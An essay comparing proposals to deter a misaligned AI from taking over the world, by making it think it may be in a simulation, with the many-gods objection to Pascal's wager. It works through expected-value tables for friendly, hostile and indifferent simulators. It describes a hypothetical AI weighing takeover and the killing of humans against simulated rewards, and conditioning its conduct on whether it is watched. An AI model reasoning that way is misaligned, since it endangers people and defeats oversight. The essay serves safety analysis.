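# Rival simulators and the many-gods objection to deterring a hostile AI with simulations

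## Simulation deterrence and the problem of rival simulators

Simulation deterrence is a plan to make a misaligned AI spare humans by giving it reason to think that it may be in a simulation whose makers reward mercy. Here, a misaligned AI is one that has goals that conflict with what humans want and is able to take over the world. The plan tries to change the AI's beliefs about where it is without changing its goals. Writers have discussed versions of the plan since at least 2007, mostly on mailing lists and internet forums.

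One difficulty with the plan resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. The wager is the argument that a person should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and the objection is that other possible gods might reward other conduct. Similarly, some simulators might reward the AI for killing humans, and others for something unrelated to humans.

### Why an AI might doubt its surroundings

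In this debate, a simulation is an artificial world detailed enough that a mind inside it sees what it would see in the real one. Base reality is the physical world that no one is simulating, and a simulator is any civilization or AI that runs a simulation containing the AI to be deterred. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" that, under certain assumptions, people may be living in a simulation.

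An AI could apply the argument to its own case. The forum essay *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) presents the counting step as an AI's train of thought. A short simulation of one momentous decision takes little compute, so for every such decision in base reality there could be millions in simulations. An AI facing such a decision should therefore think that it is probably in a simulation. This includes an AI deciding whether to carry out the first AI takeover of its planet, which is among the most momentous decisions possible.

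The AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation may not last, because a mature AI with vast hardware might be able to work out where it is. The plan is therefore aimed at a young AI that has just become able to take over and cannot yet tell a good simulation from reality. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk and a critic of the plan, thinks that present-day humans could never build a simulation good enough to fool such a system. David Matolcsi, who wrote the fullest defence of the plan, agrees but replies that this is irrelevant to what a civilization spanning galaxies could build. Such simulators could tamper with the AI's sensors and even its thinking, and the AI has no way to know how much computing power exists outside the simulation.

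### From a promise to an offer

Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message from Rolf Nelson to SL4, a futurist mailing list. Nelson asked his readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. In the first, someone invents a strong friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the second, someone accidentally releases a rogue AI that same year. Its only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do it.

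Nelson's remedy, in 2007, was a very public promise. If the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI from the other future, give the copy the same beliefs and observations, and run it until it believed that it was about to decide humanity's fate. If the copy went ahead with the destruction, he would shut it down before its calculation finished. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let the calculation finish. The real rogue AI, having read the whole internet, would know of the promise and could not be sure that it was not the copy.

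Rolf Nelson soon found a forerunner in philosophy, which he pointed to in a short blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga gives a villain, Dr. Evil, reason to think that he may be a duplicate who faces torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should give in, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Bostrom later gave the AI version its usual name, anthropic capture. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, lists it among methods for controlling what an AI can do.

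The most developed proposal is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). In it, a civilization has solved the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that wants what its makers want, and has settled a large part of the universe. It spends a small fraction of its wealth simulating many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If computer simulations are not convincing enough, it can use physical planets under a shell of fake stars, with tiny robots keeping watch.

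In each of these worlds the simulators wait for a misaligned AI to take over and then observe what it does. Matolcsi specifies the conduct that earns the reward:

- The AI stabilizes the world and prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise does not harm the humans.
- It changes its own code so that it can never harm them later, and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only as far as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out.
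- It makes this change before it becomes smart or well-informed enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation.

Most importantly, the protection for humans is already part of the AI's code before the AI becomes confident that nobody is simulating it. An AI in base reality that follows these rules will go on to conquer the rest of the universe, and its confidence will grow steadily as it does, since few simulators would devote enough computing power to simulate a universe of that size.

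An AI that passes gets 10 planets in the simulators' own universe, which it may use as it likes as long as it does not torture sentient beings. An AI that harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has changed its code, can expect, at best, a server to run on. Between these outcomes, Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover, and would still give 2 planets to an AI that did no more than leave some humans permanently alive and free.

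Matolcsi insists that this is an offer, not a threat, and the difference could determine whether the AI accepts. In decision theory, a threat is a commitment to make someone worse off unless they comply, even though carrying it out would also make the threatener worse off. Giving in to threats invites more of them, so a sophisticated AI might ignore them on principle. Matolcsi therefore wants every simulated AI to be better off for having existed. The server for those that refuse is meant to help ensure this, and it also has an ethical purpose.

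The line is less clear in the terms Matolcsi proposes for an AI that cares only about its own survival. Such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, would have a 50 percent chance if it merely spared them, and would have at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them needlessly. He keeps that last chance above zero so that the AI still benefits from having been created. But an AI that takes its current existence for granted may not see a 75 percent chance of being switched off as part of a benefit.

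### The calculation with one simulator

Whether the offer should influence the AI depends on expected value, the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by the AI's credence (degree of belief) that it will occur. Suppose the AI wants to fill planets with paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, and values ten planets ten times as much as one. Suppose also that it considers only two possibilities, that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations, with credence *p*, and that it is in base reality, with credence 1 − *p*.

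Sparing the humans costs it one planet if it is in base reality and brings it ten if it is in a simulation. It does better by sparing them when

10*p* > 1 − *p*, which is to say when *p* > 1/11,

or about 9 percent (author's arithmetic). At a credence of one half, mercy has an expected gain of 5 planets and an expected cost of half a planet. The server counts for nothing in this sum. Nor does the simulated Earth, which contains no real matter for paperclips.

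In October 2007, Nelson did a similar calculation for a different kind of AI, one that cares only about keeping its reward signal switched on. He assigned a value of 1 to seizing the world without regard for people and 0.999 to seizing it while leaving them reasonable autonomy. A simulated AI that shows no mercy is shut down and receives 0. If *p* is the AI's credence that it is in a simulation, ruthlessness has an expected value of 1 − *p*, while mercy yields 0.999 whether or not the AI is simulated. Mercy is therefore the better choice at any credence above 0.001. Both thresholds follow from one formula: the credence must exceed the loss from showing mercy divided by the sum of that loss and the reward for mercy (author's arithmetic). Nelson's threshold is lower because his AI can get nearly everything it wants inside a simulation, whereas simulators have to give a paperclip maker real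 planets.

The credence depends on how likely humans were to succeed and on how many simulations the successful civilizations would run. Let *q* be the chance that a civilization like ours solves alignment and carries out the plan, and assume for simplicity that every other case ends in a real takeover. If the successful civilization runs *N* simulations and gives the AI *R* planets in each, mercy is worthwhile for the AI when *q* × *N* × *R* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *q* is 1 percent, the simulators must give away more than 99 planets in total, so ten simulations at ten planets each would be just enough (author's arithmetic). Matolcsi does not fix the number of simulations, but says that the successful civilization should estimate how lucky it was and set the number and the reward accordingly.

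*N* and *R* appear in that condition only as a product. Matolcsi agreed in the discussion under his post that, for an AI that strictly maximizes expected value, a million simulations that each reward it with ten planets are no better than one that rewards it with ten million. He still prefers the million simulations, because an AI that reasons less strictly may respond to how likely it is to be in a simulation. He also concedes that it is unclear whether this kind of simple counting is valid in an infinite universe.

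Soares suspects that *q* may be hopelessly small. He estimated that if victory required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would struggle to buy the losers a single star with all the matter they owned. Matolcsi answers that the relevant chance is that of any civilization roughly like ours, including one starting from humanity's position 200 years ago, and not just the one now in trouble. A commenter doubted that anything said today could bind people who have already survived and would rather keep their planets. Matolcsi granted that no such promise is strictly binding but expected to keep his own, much as a rich adult might honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a tiny fraction of his money on action figures. Another reply was that the young AI would not know whether the survivors would keep their promise, and would put the chance at one half. When *q* is small, that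 roughly doubles the number of planets needed (author's arithmetic).

Sparing humans may also make an AI lose more than one planet. The fastest way to launch probes across the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable, so sparing humans may delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts 3 more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is far more than 10 planets, but only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for rival alien civilizations, which he thinks are at least 100 million light years away, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He believes that enough people would agree to set aside one part in 10 million to compensate the AI. The reward is then again ten times the loss, and the threshold stays at one in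 eleven (author's arithmetic). The loss might also be smaller, since an AI could build its factories on Mars, or might want a long time to think before launching anything.

Matolcsi regards the scheme as basically a form of acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Humans in a world where alignment succeeded give up planets, and an AI in a world where alignment failed gives up the Earth. Matolcsi acknowledges that giving up ten or more planets to save one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in existence as possible. He is counting on people with a more ordinary morality, who do not want their friends and their friends' children to die.

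### Other simulators

The calculation depends on who the simulators are. The AI weighs base reality against one kind of simulation, made by simulators who want humans alive. Soares doubted that enough simulators would care about humanity in particular to reward an AI for sparing it. "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" he asked. A simulator might just as well reward the AI for pursuing its own goals skilfully, or for filling space with molecular corkscrews.

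This objection is hard to dismiss, because an AI that knew it was in a simulation still would not know which conduct would be rewarded. Evidence that raises its credence in simulators of some kind may do little to raise its credence in the kind that deterrence depends on. Nelson's December 2007 list of six things that could go wrong with his plan does not include an outside simulator with other wishes. Matolcsi does consider this possibility. He allows that the AI might find so many reasons for simulating Earth that it becomes radically uncertain about what its simulators want, and then either ignores them or obeys the most likely ones, who may or may not care about humans. He thinks it quite unlikely that many of the alternatives would be about as probable as simulation by a successful humanity.

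A friendly simulator rewards the AI for sparing humans, a hostile simulator rewards it for not sparing them, and an indifferent simulator gives rewards that do not depend on how the AI treats humans. These labels describe only the rewards, so a simulator with no affection for people still counts as friendly if it rewards the AI for sparing them. A rival simulator is one that is either hostile or indifferent.

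Rivals can undermine the incentive through cancellation, dilution or outbidding. Cancellation happens when the AI thinks that ten planets for mercy and ten planets for slaughter are equally likely, so the expected rewards roughly offset each other, leaving only what the AI gives up by showing mercy. Dilution happens when friendly simulators are so small a share of the possibilities that their reward no longer makes up for that loss, even if no other simulator is hostile. Outbidding happens when a party that wants the Earth's matter for its obelisks offers the AI more for it than friendly simulators offer for leaving it alone. The rival could also be the AI's future self, since a misaligned AI that has already won could run counter-simulations, which are meant to reassure its younger self or reward it for ignoring humans.

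## The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

The worry about rival rewards is much older than simulation deterrence and comes from the debate over Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a French mathematician, left the wager in unfinished notes when he died in 1662. He held that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that belief was the better bet.

### The wager as a decision table

Pascal worked up to the argument through a coin toss. Suppose that the chance that God exists is one half, and that believing costs a person one life, the earthly one. It would be foolish to refuse if the prize were three lives, and Christianity promises an eternity. Pascal then realized that he did not need the even odds. If the prize is infinite, any positive chance of winning it outweighs every finite cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds four arguments in the notes, and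 this is the one that philosophers usually mean by the wager. They set it out as a table:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Each entry is a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the person choosing. The three *f*s stand for finite numbers. The expected utilities are then

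wager for God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ = ∞

wager against God: *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃ = a finite number.

Belief therefore has infinite expected utility even for someone who thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that God exists, and only a probability of exactly zero avoids this result. Some authors think unbelievers go to hell, so they replace *f*₂ with minus infinity, which favors belief even more. Few people can believe at will, so in practice wagering for God means taking steps that encourage belief, such as joining a religious community.

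The conclusion depends on three premises: that the table is right, that the probability that God exists is positive, and that a rational person maximizes expected utility. The many-gods objection is that the table is wrong because it includes only one possible god.

### Diderot's imam and the god who punishes believers

Denis Diderot replied to Pascal in the eighteenth century that an imam "could reason just as well this way". Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* presents the objection as a table with two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. If both are possible, Christianity and Islam each have infinite expected utility, and the wager gives no reason to prefer either. Atheism is still the worse choice, because its expected utility is finite. Some defenders, among them Jeff Jordan and Bradley Armour-Garb, accept this and argue that the wager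 at least supports belief in some god.

An atheist might respond by adding the possibility of a god who saves everyone. Atheism then has infinite expected utility too, but as Duncan points out, it is still the riskier bet. An atheist is saved only if that god exists, while a Christian is saved if either that god or the one who favours Christians exists.

The atheist therefore needs a god who prefers atheists. Jordan traces this idea to Leslie Stephen in 1898, and J. L. Mackie and Michael Martin revived it in the 1980s. Martin's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention, is a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a god with a better motive, the "Professor's God", who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when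 evidence is lacking and punishes those who adopt theism out of self-interest. Duncan uses the term "skeptic-favoring god" for one who saves non-theists and annihilates theists. With this god included, the table becomes symmetrical:

| | Christian-favouring god exists | Muslim-favouring god exists | Sceptic-favouring god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
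| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose non-theism | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

The atheist only has to admit some chance that the sceptic-favouring god exists, without believing in it. The infinite reward could also come from something other than a god. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagined undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

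Other philosophers have invented gods with sillier demands. One requires people to step on every third crack in the pavement, and another rewards only those who prefer Chardonnay to all other wines. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack 2012) uses as its main example a god who insists that people wear purple slippers indoors. There could be infinitely many such gods, each demanding a slightly different shade of purple.

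### Three complaints with one name

Philosophers use the phrase "many-gods objection" for three different complaints:

- Opposite rewards cancel exactly, so the possible gods leave a person with no reason to believe or to disbelieve.
- The wager does not show which god to choose.
- The calculation is incomplete until it includes every possible god.

Diderot's remark shows only that the wager gives no reason to prefer one god to another. That is a serious problem for Pascal, who wanted to convert people to Catholicism, but not for someone who wants to show that atheism is a bad bet.

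Exact cancellation is harder to establish. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, give a table in which each of Christianity, Islam and atheism, if true, brings infinite reward to those who chose it and infinite punishment to everyone else. Every row then adds up to infinity plus minus infinity, which has no value in ordinary arithmetic, so the calculation breaks down instead of giving zero. With finite rewards the sum can be zero, but only if the probabilities and the sizes of the rewards balance precisely. The philosopher Askell, in *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, doubts that belief and unbelief could ever be exactly equally likely to lead to heaven. "What could be the evidential basis for this perfect symmetry?" she asks. If they were equally likely, she adds, a person could break the tie with some other consideration or flip a coin.

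In reply to the charge of incompleteness, Jackson and Rogers argue that there are infinitely many ways the world could be in any decision, and nobody lists them all before deciding. If a complete list were necessary, decision theory would be useless for everything. This is a fair point about ordinary decisions, where the neglected possibilities are unlikely and have limited stakes. The wager is different because a neglected god may offer as much as the god in the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Roy Sorensen, makes the similar point that it seems irrational to dismiss an option one admits is possible when the stakes are high enough. Pascal's defenders can hardly disagree, since they give the atheist the same reason to take an unlikely god seriously.

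### Which gods belong in the table

Jordan responds by admitting only gods with "the backing of a living tradition". He argues that generations of inquirers have examined the established religions, whereas nobody has examined the purple-slipper god, which is therefore "maximally implausible". He compares this god to the possibility that a tossed coin will land on its edge, which people rightly ignore when they bet on heads or tails.

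Pasternack, who also defends the wager, finds this unconvincing. Past thinkers may have been as intelligent as people today, but they knew less. Thomas Aquinas argued that motion requires a first mover, and Isaac Newton's principle of inertia undermined the argument. The belief that demons cause disease was also traditional for centuries. Under Jordan's rule, the first Christians should have rejected Christianity, since it did not yet have a tradition. An appeal to religious tradition is also unlikely to persuade the unbelievers Pascal was writing for.

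Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, criticizes Jordan on both epistemological and anthropological grounds. In his article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka adds that refusing to consider "bizarre" gods is hard to distinguish from emotional prejudice. Even some traditional religions are a problem for Pascal, and Saka gives the example of an atheistic form of Buddhism in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds, including of any belief in God. The wager also can't be defended on the grounds that Catholicism and agnosticism were the only live options in Pascal's France, because the French had already learned of Islam from the Crusades and of Protestantism from their own religious wars.

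Samuel Lebens has defended a more personal restriction, under which some people may ignore all religions but one when they wager. This could excuse an individual for leaving other gods out of the decision table, but it would not make those gods any less likely.

William Lycan and George Schlesinger propose simplicity as a different filter. They argue that a god with a special interest in slippers is a more complicated hypothesis than a god without one, so it should receive a lower probability. Schlesinger also appeals to testimony, to the sublimity of the traditional God, and to the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. Saka replies that people who accept a version of that principle strong enough to lead to God are probably theists already, and that it gives people who reject it no reason to think God likelier than atheistic Buddhism. He thinks the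 appeal to simplicity fails too, because it at most makes the slipper god less probable, and the original wager depends on the claim that any probability above zero is enough.

Pasternack wants a defence that does not rely on religious tradition or outside evidence. He treats the wager as a decision under ignorance, in which the chooser knows only that the relevant probability is above zero. There are rules for such decisions, such as choosing the act with the best worst outcome, but Pasternack relies instead on four conditions that he thinks a god must satisfy before anyone can sensibly bet on it:

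- The same choice must always lead to the same outcome. This excludes trickster gods such as Loki, who might reward one follower and damn another on a whim.
- The outcome must depend on the choice. If a god saves everyone, there is nothing to gain by betting on that god and possibly something to lose.
- The god must not give the chooser reason to distrust his own reasoning. Someone who bets on an evil deceiver can no longer trust the calculation that led to the bet.
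- The god must be just. Pasternack borrows this from Immanuel Kant, who held that practical reasoning presupposes a universe in which happiness eventually matches moral worth.

The purple-slipper god fails one of the last two conditions. If slippers are the most important thing in life, people's sense of value is so faulty that they cannot trust themselves to wager. If slippers are as trivial as they seem, the god is unjust. Pasternack acknowledges that the second half of this argument depends on Kant being right.

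Pasternack's condition that the outcome must depend on the choice is the most secure, because a reward that everyone receives adds the same amount to every row of the table. His other conditions are more doubtful. They may show that nobody can sensibly bet on a trickster or a deceiver, but such a being could still exist and determine what happens to people who bet on another god. In Pasternack's own table for the trickster, the outcome is unknown in every row, including the traditional believer's. The sceptic-favouring god, which is the one atheists need, may also satisfy all four conditions. It behaves consistently, treats people differently according to their choices and does not deceive them, and rewarding honest doubt is arguably just. Pasternack describes his strategy as one of attrition and does not claim to have eliminated every rival.

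### When infinite rewards tie

The symmetrical table seems to defeat the wager because every row has the same infinite expected utility. Duncan thinks this must be a defect in the method, and illustrates it with two lotteries. In each, someone draws a ball from a million, of which one is white and the rest are black. The SAFE BET ticket wins on any black ball, and the LONG SHOT ticket wins only on the white one. Everyone would choose SAFE BET if the prize were a million dollars. If the prize is infinite happiness, the tickets have the same expected utility, but SAFE BET is still obviously better.

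Schlesinger and Jordan therefore add the rule that when several options have infinite expected utility, one should choose the option most likely to produce an infinite reward. Suppose a person gives a 2 percent chance to a god who saves only believers and a 1 percent chance to a god who saves only unbelievers. Believing and not believing both have infinite expected utility, but under the rule she should believe. The mere possibility of the second god no longer defeats the wager.

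Suppose she also gives a 1.5 percent chance to Saka's atheistic Buddhism, and that here too only unbelievers can be saved. The chance of salvation through unbelief rises to 2.5 percent, so the rule now favours unbelief, even though the believers' god is still the most likely single possibility (author's arithmetic). The complaint about incompleteness therefore has some force, because the rule compares the total probability of salvation under each choice, and adding possibilities to the table can change those totals.

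The rule also ignores how good each heaven is and how bad each hell is. Paul Bartha proposed a theory of relative utilities for comparing infinite rewards with one another. Askell notes that it ranks any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward, and a larger chance of an infinite reward above a smaller chance. In a later paper, Bartha applied the replicator dynamics to the many-gods objection. Biologists use these equations to describe how competing types spread or die out in a population.

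Jackson and Rogers offer a simpler method. They assume that nobody can feel infinite pleasure at any moment, so an infinite heaven must provide a finite amount of pleasure each year, forever. They calculate the expected value of each choice over a finite period, then look at the ratio between these values as the period grows without limit.

In their example, a fictional man named Peter has to choose between eight simplified worldviews. His credence is 50 percent in atheism, 20 percent in universalism (the view that everyone goes to heaven), and 10 percent each in Buddhism and a worldview loosely based on Plato. He gives 3 percent each to Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam, and 1 percent to Christianity. A correct choice brings ten units of pleasure a year. A wrong one brings ten units of pain, or twenty if Islam or Christianity is true, but none if universalism is true.

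Over the first hundred years, atheism is the best choice. At 10,000 years Plato's worldview and Buddhism are tied for first, and at 100 trillion years Buddhism leads alone. But in this example only universalism, Mormonism, Hinduism, Islam and Christianity have afterlives that never end, and these eventually outweigh everything else. In the limit, Islam scores 5, Mormonism and Hinduism 4, Christianity 3 and the other four worldviews 2. Universalism scores only 2 despite Peter's high credence in it because its heaven is open to him whatever he chooses. Islam scores higher than Mormonism and Hinduism, which he considers just as likely, because its hell is twice as painful.

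This method makes the many-gods objection part of the calculation, but it supports a good deal less than Pascal wanted. Christianity is no longer guaranteed to be the best bet, and Jackson and Rogers accept that someone with a high enough credence in an atheists' heaven should remain an atheist. They defend the claim that infinite consequences deserve special attention, with finite ones serving only to break ties.

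They also consider a jealous god who would rather people practised no religion than the wrong one, an idea they credit to Homer Simpson. They reply that many religions ask for the same things, such as prayer and help for the poor, so a follower of the wrong religion would still do much of what the true god wants.

### Duncan's ambitious and modest objections

Duncan distinguishes two versions of the many-gods objection. The ambitious version is that the wager fails if a god who favours sceptics has any probability above zero. Duncan rejects this version. He argues that if it is irrational to be indifferent between the lotteries SAFE BET and LONG SHOT, it is also irrational to treat two gods alike merely because both are possible.

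To compare their probabilities, Duncan replaces the infinite reward with *H*, a finite number as large as anyone likes. Christian belief then has a higher expected utility than non-theism when

*p*(Christian-favouring) − *p*(sceptic-favouring) > *f*/*H*,

where *f* combines all the ordinary earthly gains and losses. Since *H* is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero, and the choice depends on which god is more probable. Even a tiny difference is enough. If the Christian-favouring god has a probability of 0.00002 and the sceptic-favouring god 0.00001, belief is incomparably better.

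In the modest version, which Duncan accepts, nobody can tell which of the two gods is more probable. He first argues that both are extremely unlikely, because a morally perfect god would not exclude people from salvation for innocent beliefs. The philosopher Philip Quinn had replied that salvation is a gift nobody deserves, so nobody can complain of being left out. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children deserved candy, but the teacher still acted wrongly. Duncan does not consider his argument a proof, so he gives both gods a small positive probability, well below 1 percent.

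Scripture supports the Christian-favouring god, though Duncan regards it as very weak evidence. The sceptic-favouring god has a moral advantage. Pascal's argument is for people who lack sufficient evidence that God exists, and in that situation the non-theist respects the evidence. A god who withholds evidence and then rewards people for noticing the lack is unjust, but less unjust than one who withholds it and then demands belief. Duncan thinks human judgment is not precise enough to weigh scripture against this moral advantage when both gods are so improbable. The wager therefore recommends neither belief nor unbelief.

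Askell weighs similar evidence and reaches a different conclusion. She counts God's apparent hiddenness and people's ability to proportion their beliefs to the evidence in favour of a god who dislikes belief, but suspects that people's ability to calculate expected utilities and the long history of testimony to gods who want belief count more strongly against one. She adds that anyone who argues this way has already accepted Pascal's method and disagrees only about what God wants.

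The dispute depends partly on whether a person with unclear evidence may withhold judgment about which god is more probable, as Duncan's conclusion requires. Withholding judgment is different from believing that the gods are equally probable. If the person must instead assign each god an exact probability, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and the reward is so large that even the smallest difference decides which god to wager on. Someone who maximizes expected utility with exact probabilities could therefore accept every step of Duncan's moral argument and still find that the wager favours one side.

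### When an invented god counts

An invented god matters when there is some reason to think it is about as likely as the god it is supposed to offset. A description alone is not enough. It would be enough only if all infinite rewards were equally good whatever their probability, and the lotteries are a strong reason to reject this.

The purple-slipper god does not meet this standard. For every god who rewards wearing purple slippers, we can imagine another who punishes it, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The sceptic-favouring god is also a philosopher's invention, but Duncan can give it an intelligible motive, which is to reward people for believing only what the evidence supports. That makes it more probable than an arbitrary god, though perhaps less probable than one supported by centuries of testimony. The objection is also stronger if the invented god is one of many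 that would reward the same conduct, since their probabilities add up.

A low probability may not matter if the inventor can increase the reward to make up for it. Jackson and Rogers assume a limit on momentary pleasure partly because, without one, a "super-worldview" could promise so much pleasure that it would win at almost any credence. Alan Hájek has raised a related problem for finite heavens, that rival sects could keep promising larger rewards than one another. Duncan replies that *H* only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, so no sect can gain by naming a larger number. But this reply works only if every god offers the same kind of reward.

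Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" gives the problem a more everyday form. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to return far more money tomorrow, raising the offer until it outweighs the victim's doubts. Jackson and Rogers suggest that the victim should become more doubtful as the promise grows, and that a mugger who asks how doubtful she is before naming a figure gives her another reason to distrust him. The same suspicion is reasonable when someone proposes a god and picks its reward to win an argument. But suspicion protects the victim only if her credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises.

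## How rival simulators can cancel, dilute or outbid an incentive

Pascal's god offers an infinite reward, but simulators can offer only finite rewards, such as planets or computing time. An AI can therefore add up its possible gains and losses with ordinary arithmetic, and a rival simulator matters only in proportion to its probability and the size of the reward it offers.

### The calculation with rival simulators

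Let *f* be the AI's credence that a friendly simulator is running its world, *h* its credence that a hostile simulator is, and *b* its credence that it is in base reality. Any remaining credence goes to indifferent simulators. Suppose that friendly and hostile simulators both pay *R* planets for the conduct they want, and that sparing humans in base reality costs the AI *c* planets. The AI's net gain from sparing humans is then

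*fR* − *hR* − *bc*.

An AI that spares the humans gains *R* planets if its simulator is friendly, forfeits *R* planets if its simulator is hostile, and loses *c* planets if nobody is simulating it. Indifferent simulators don't affect the decision because they give the AI the same reward whatever happens to the humans, just as a god who saves everyone adds the same amount to every row of Pascal's table. An AI that maximizes expected value spares the humans if the sum of these gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, is positive.

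The table gives examples in which an AI that shows mercy gives up one planet. The formula and all the figures calculated from it are the author's own.

| *f* | *h* | *b* | *R* (planets) | Net gain from mercy (planets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1,000 | +49.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1995 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |
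| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 10 | −0.35 |

In the top row, friendly simulators are four times as likely as hostile ones, and the AI expects a net gain of one planet from showing mercy. When *h* rises to 0.15, that gain falls to zero. Friendly simulators' remaining lead of 0.05, multiplied by ten planets, is worth half a planet, which is exactly what the AI expects to lose by showing mercy in base reality. Deterrence therefore fails before hostile simulators become as likely as friendly ones.

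In the table, the extra credence in hostile simulators comes from credence in indifferent ones. If it came from base reality instead, *b* would fall to 0.4, and mercy would still have an expected gain of 0.1 planets.

Rearranging the formula gives the condition for mercy to be worthwhile:

*f* − *h* > *bc*/*R*.

This condition has the same form as Duncan's for choosing between two gods. Friendly simulators must be more likely than hostile ones by a margin that shrinks as the reward grows. With a reward of 1,000 planets, the AI should spare the humans unless *h* is at least 0.1995.

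The results depend only on the ratio of *c* to *R*, so they also hold if mercy delays the AI's expansion and deprives it of far more than a planet, as long as the reward increases in proportion. Nelson's AI, which cares only about its reward signal, resembles the case with the 1,000-planet reward. With his values of 0.999 for mercy and 1 for ruthlessness, and with *f* and *b* still at 0.2 and 0.5, the break-even value of *h* is about 0.1993.

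### Why the rewards do not have to cancel exactly

If *R* were infinite, the formula would break down in the same way as the wager with opposite infinite rewards, even if the AI's credence in a hostile simulator were only one in a billion. With a reward of ten planets, the same credence reduces the expected value of mercy by a hundred-millionth of a planet. A critic of simulation deterrence therefore has to argue that *h* is large enough to matter, not just that a hostile simulator is possible.

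If rewards are finite and equal in size, those from friendly and hostile simulators cancel exactly only when *h* equals *f*, which is a single point in a wide range. The doubts about perfect symmetry between gods apply here too. But the critic doesn't need perfect symmetry, because when the rewards nearly cancel, the AI can still gain the planet by acting against humans. A person who thinks two gods are equally likely has no such reason to favor one over the other.

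This gives the critic an advantage, but a small one when the reward is large. The gap between the break-even value of *h* and exact equality is *bc*/*R*, or 0.05 for a reward of ten planets and 0.0005 for a reward of 1,000. If friendly simulators offer a large reward, the critic has to show that hostile simulators are almost as likely as friendly ones, or that they offer more.

Hostile simulators could offer a larger reward. If they offer *S* planets instead of *R*, the middle term of the formula becomes *hS*. With the credences in the top row of the table, a hostile simulator needs to offer only 30 planets against the friendly simulator's ten to bring the gain down to zero. Three times the reward is enough at a quarter of the probability because the AI's loss from showing mercy accounts for the rest of the reduction. Friendly simulators who foresaw this could raise their own offer.

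All of this assumes that the AI can put numbers on *f* and *h*. If it can only give each a wide range, it may not know whether their difference is positive or negative, and a larger reward won't settle the question.

### When friendly simulators are too rare

The bottom row of the table shows dilution. Friendly simulators are again four times as likely as hostile ones, but the AI now expects to lose 0.35 planets by sparing the humans. The incentive fails because a 2 percent chance of gaining ten planets does not make up for a 50 percent chance of losing one. Even if the AI ruled out hostile simulators and assigned their share to indifferent ones, it would still expect to lose 0.3 planets.

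A larger reward can fix this. In the same example, mercy becomes worthwhile once both kinds of simulator offer more than about 33 planets. But if hostile simulators are at least as likely as friendly ones and both offer the same reward, no reward is large enough to make mercy worthwhile.

A long list of indifferent simulators dilutes the incentive only if it takes credence away from friendly ones. If it takes credence away from base reality instead, it lowers the expected loss from mercy, because the AI is then less likely to be giving up a real planet. Suppose the AI keeps *f* at 0.02 and *h* at 0.005 but lowers *b* to 0.05, which leaves a credence of 0.925 in indifferent simulators. It then thinks an indifferent simulator is about 46 times as likely as a friendly one, yet mercy has an expected gain of 0.1 planets.

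The probability of friendly simulators, minus that of hostile ones, therefore only has to be high enough compared with the probability of base reality. Friendly simulators do not have to outnumber all the others. This supports a remark in a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the AI would probably spare humans even if indifferent simulators ruled their world, since it could not know that they did.

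The variety of possible AIs raises a similar worry. A commenter on Matolcsi's post supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI a civilization will build. There would then be 2<sup>100</sup> possible AIs, or about 10<sup>30</sup> (author's arithmetic), and the survivors would not have the resources to simulate every one and give each ten planets.

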